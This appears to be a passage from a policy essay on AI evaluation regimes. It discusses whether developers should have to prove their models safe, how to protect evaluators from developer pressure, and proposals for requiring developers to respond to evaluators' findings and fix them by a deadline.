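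*Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* makes the more fundamental objection that current evaluation lets companies continue unless someone else proves that a system is dangerous, when companies should have to prove that it is safe. A drug company, for example, cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. Under the current approach, an evaluator that runs out of time has the same practical effect as one that finds nothing wrong.

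The objection is persuasive for the most dangerous systems, but nobody can prove that a general-purpose model is safe today, and even the UK's institute does not claim that its evaluations can do so. If applied literally, the rule would amount to a ban, which some of its supporters would welcome. A less drastic version would require developers to produce specified evidence before training or releasing a model, and treat missing evidence as a reason to wait.

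A duty to act also puts evaluators under more pressure, because a developer would have far more reason to influence a report that could stop a release worth billions of dollars. Evaluators would then need stronger protection than they have now. It would help to separate testing a system from deciding whether the results are acceptable. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that IVOs should not decide which risks justify government intervention. An evaluator could report how often a safeguard failed, and a regulator answerable to the public could decide whether that was too often.

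Lawmakers could start by requiring developers to reply to evaluators, a duty like the one large platforms in Europe already have. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators of frontier AI could recommend a deadline for fixing each problem and then check whether the developer had fixed it. The developer could keep the technical details of a fix secret if publishing them would help attackers, as long as the evaluator confirmed that the fix worked. Under such a rule, Casper's team would have known what happened to the 154 findings.
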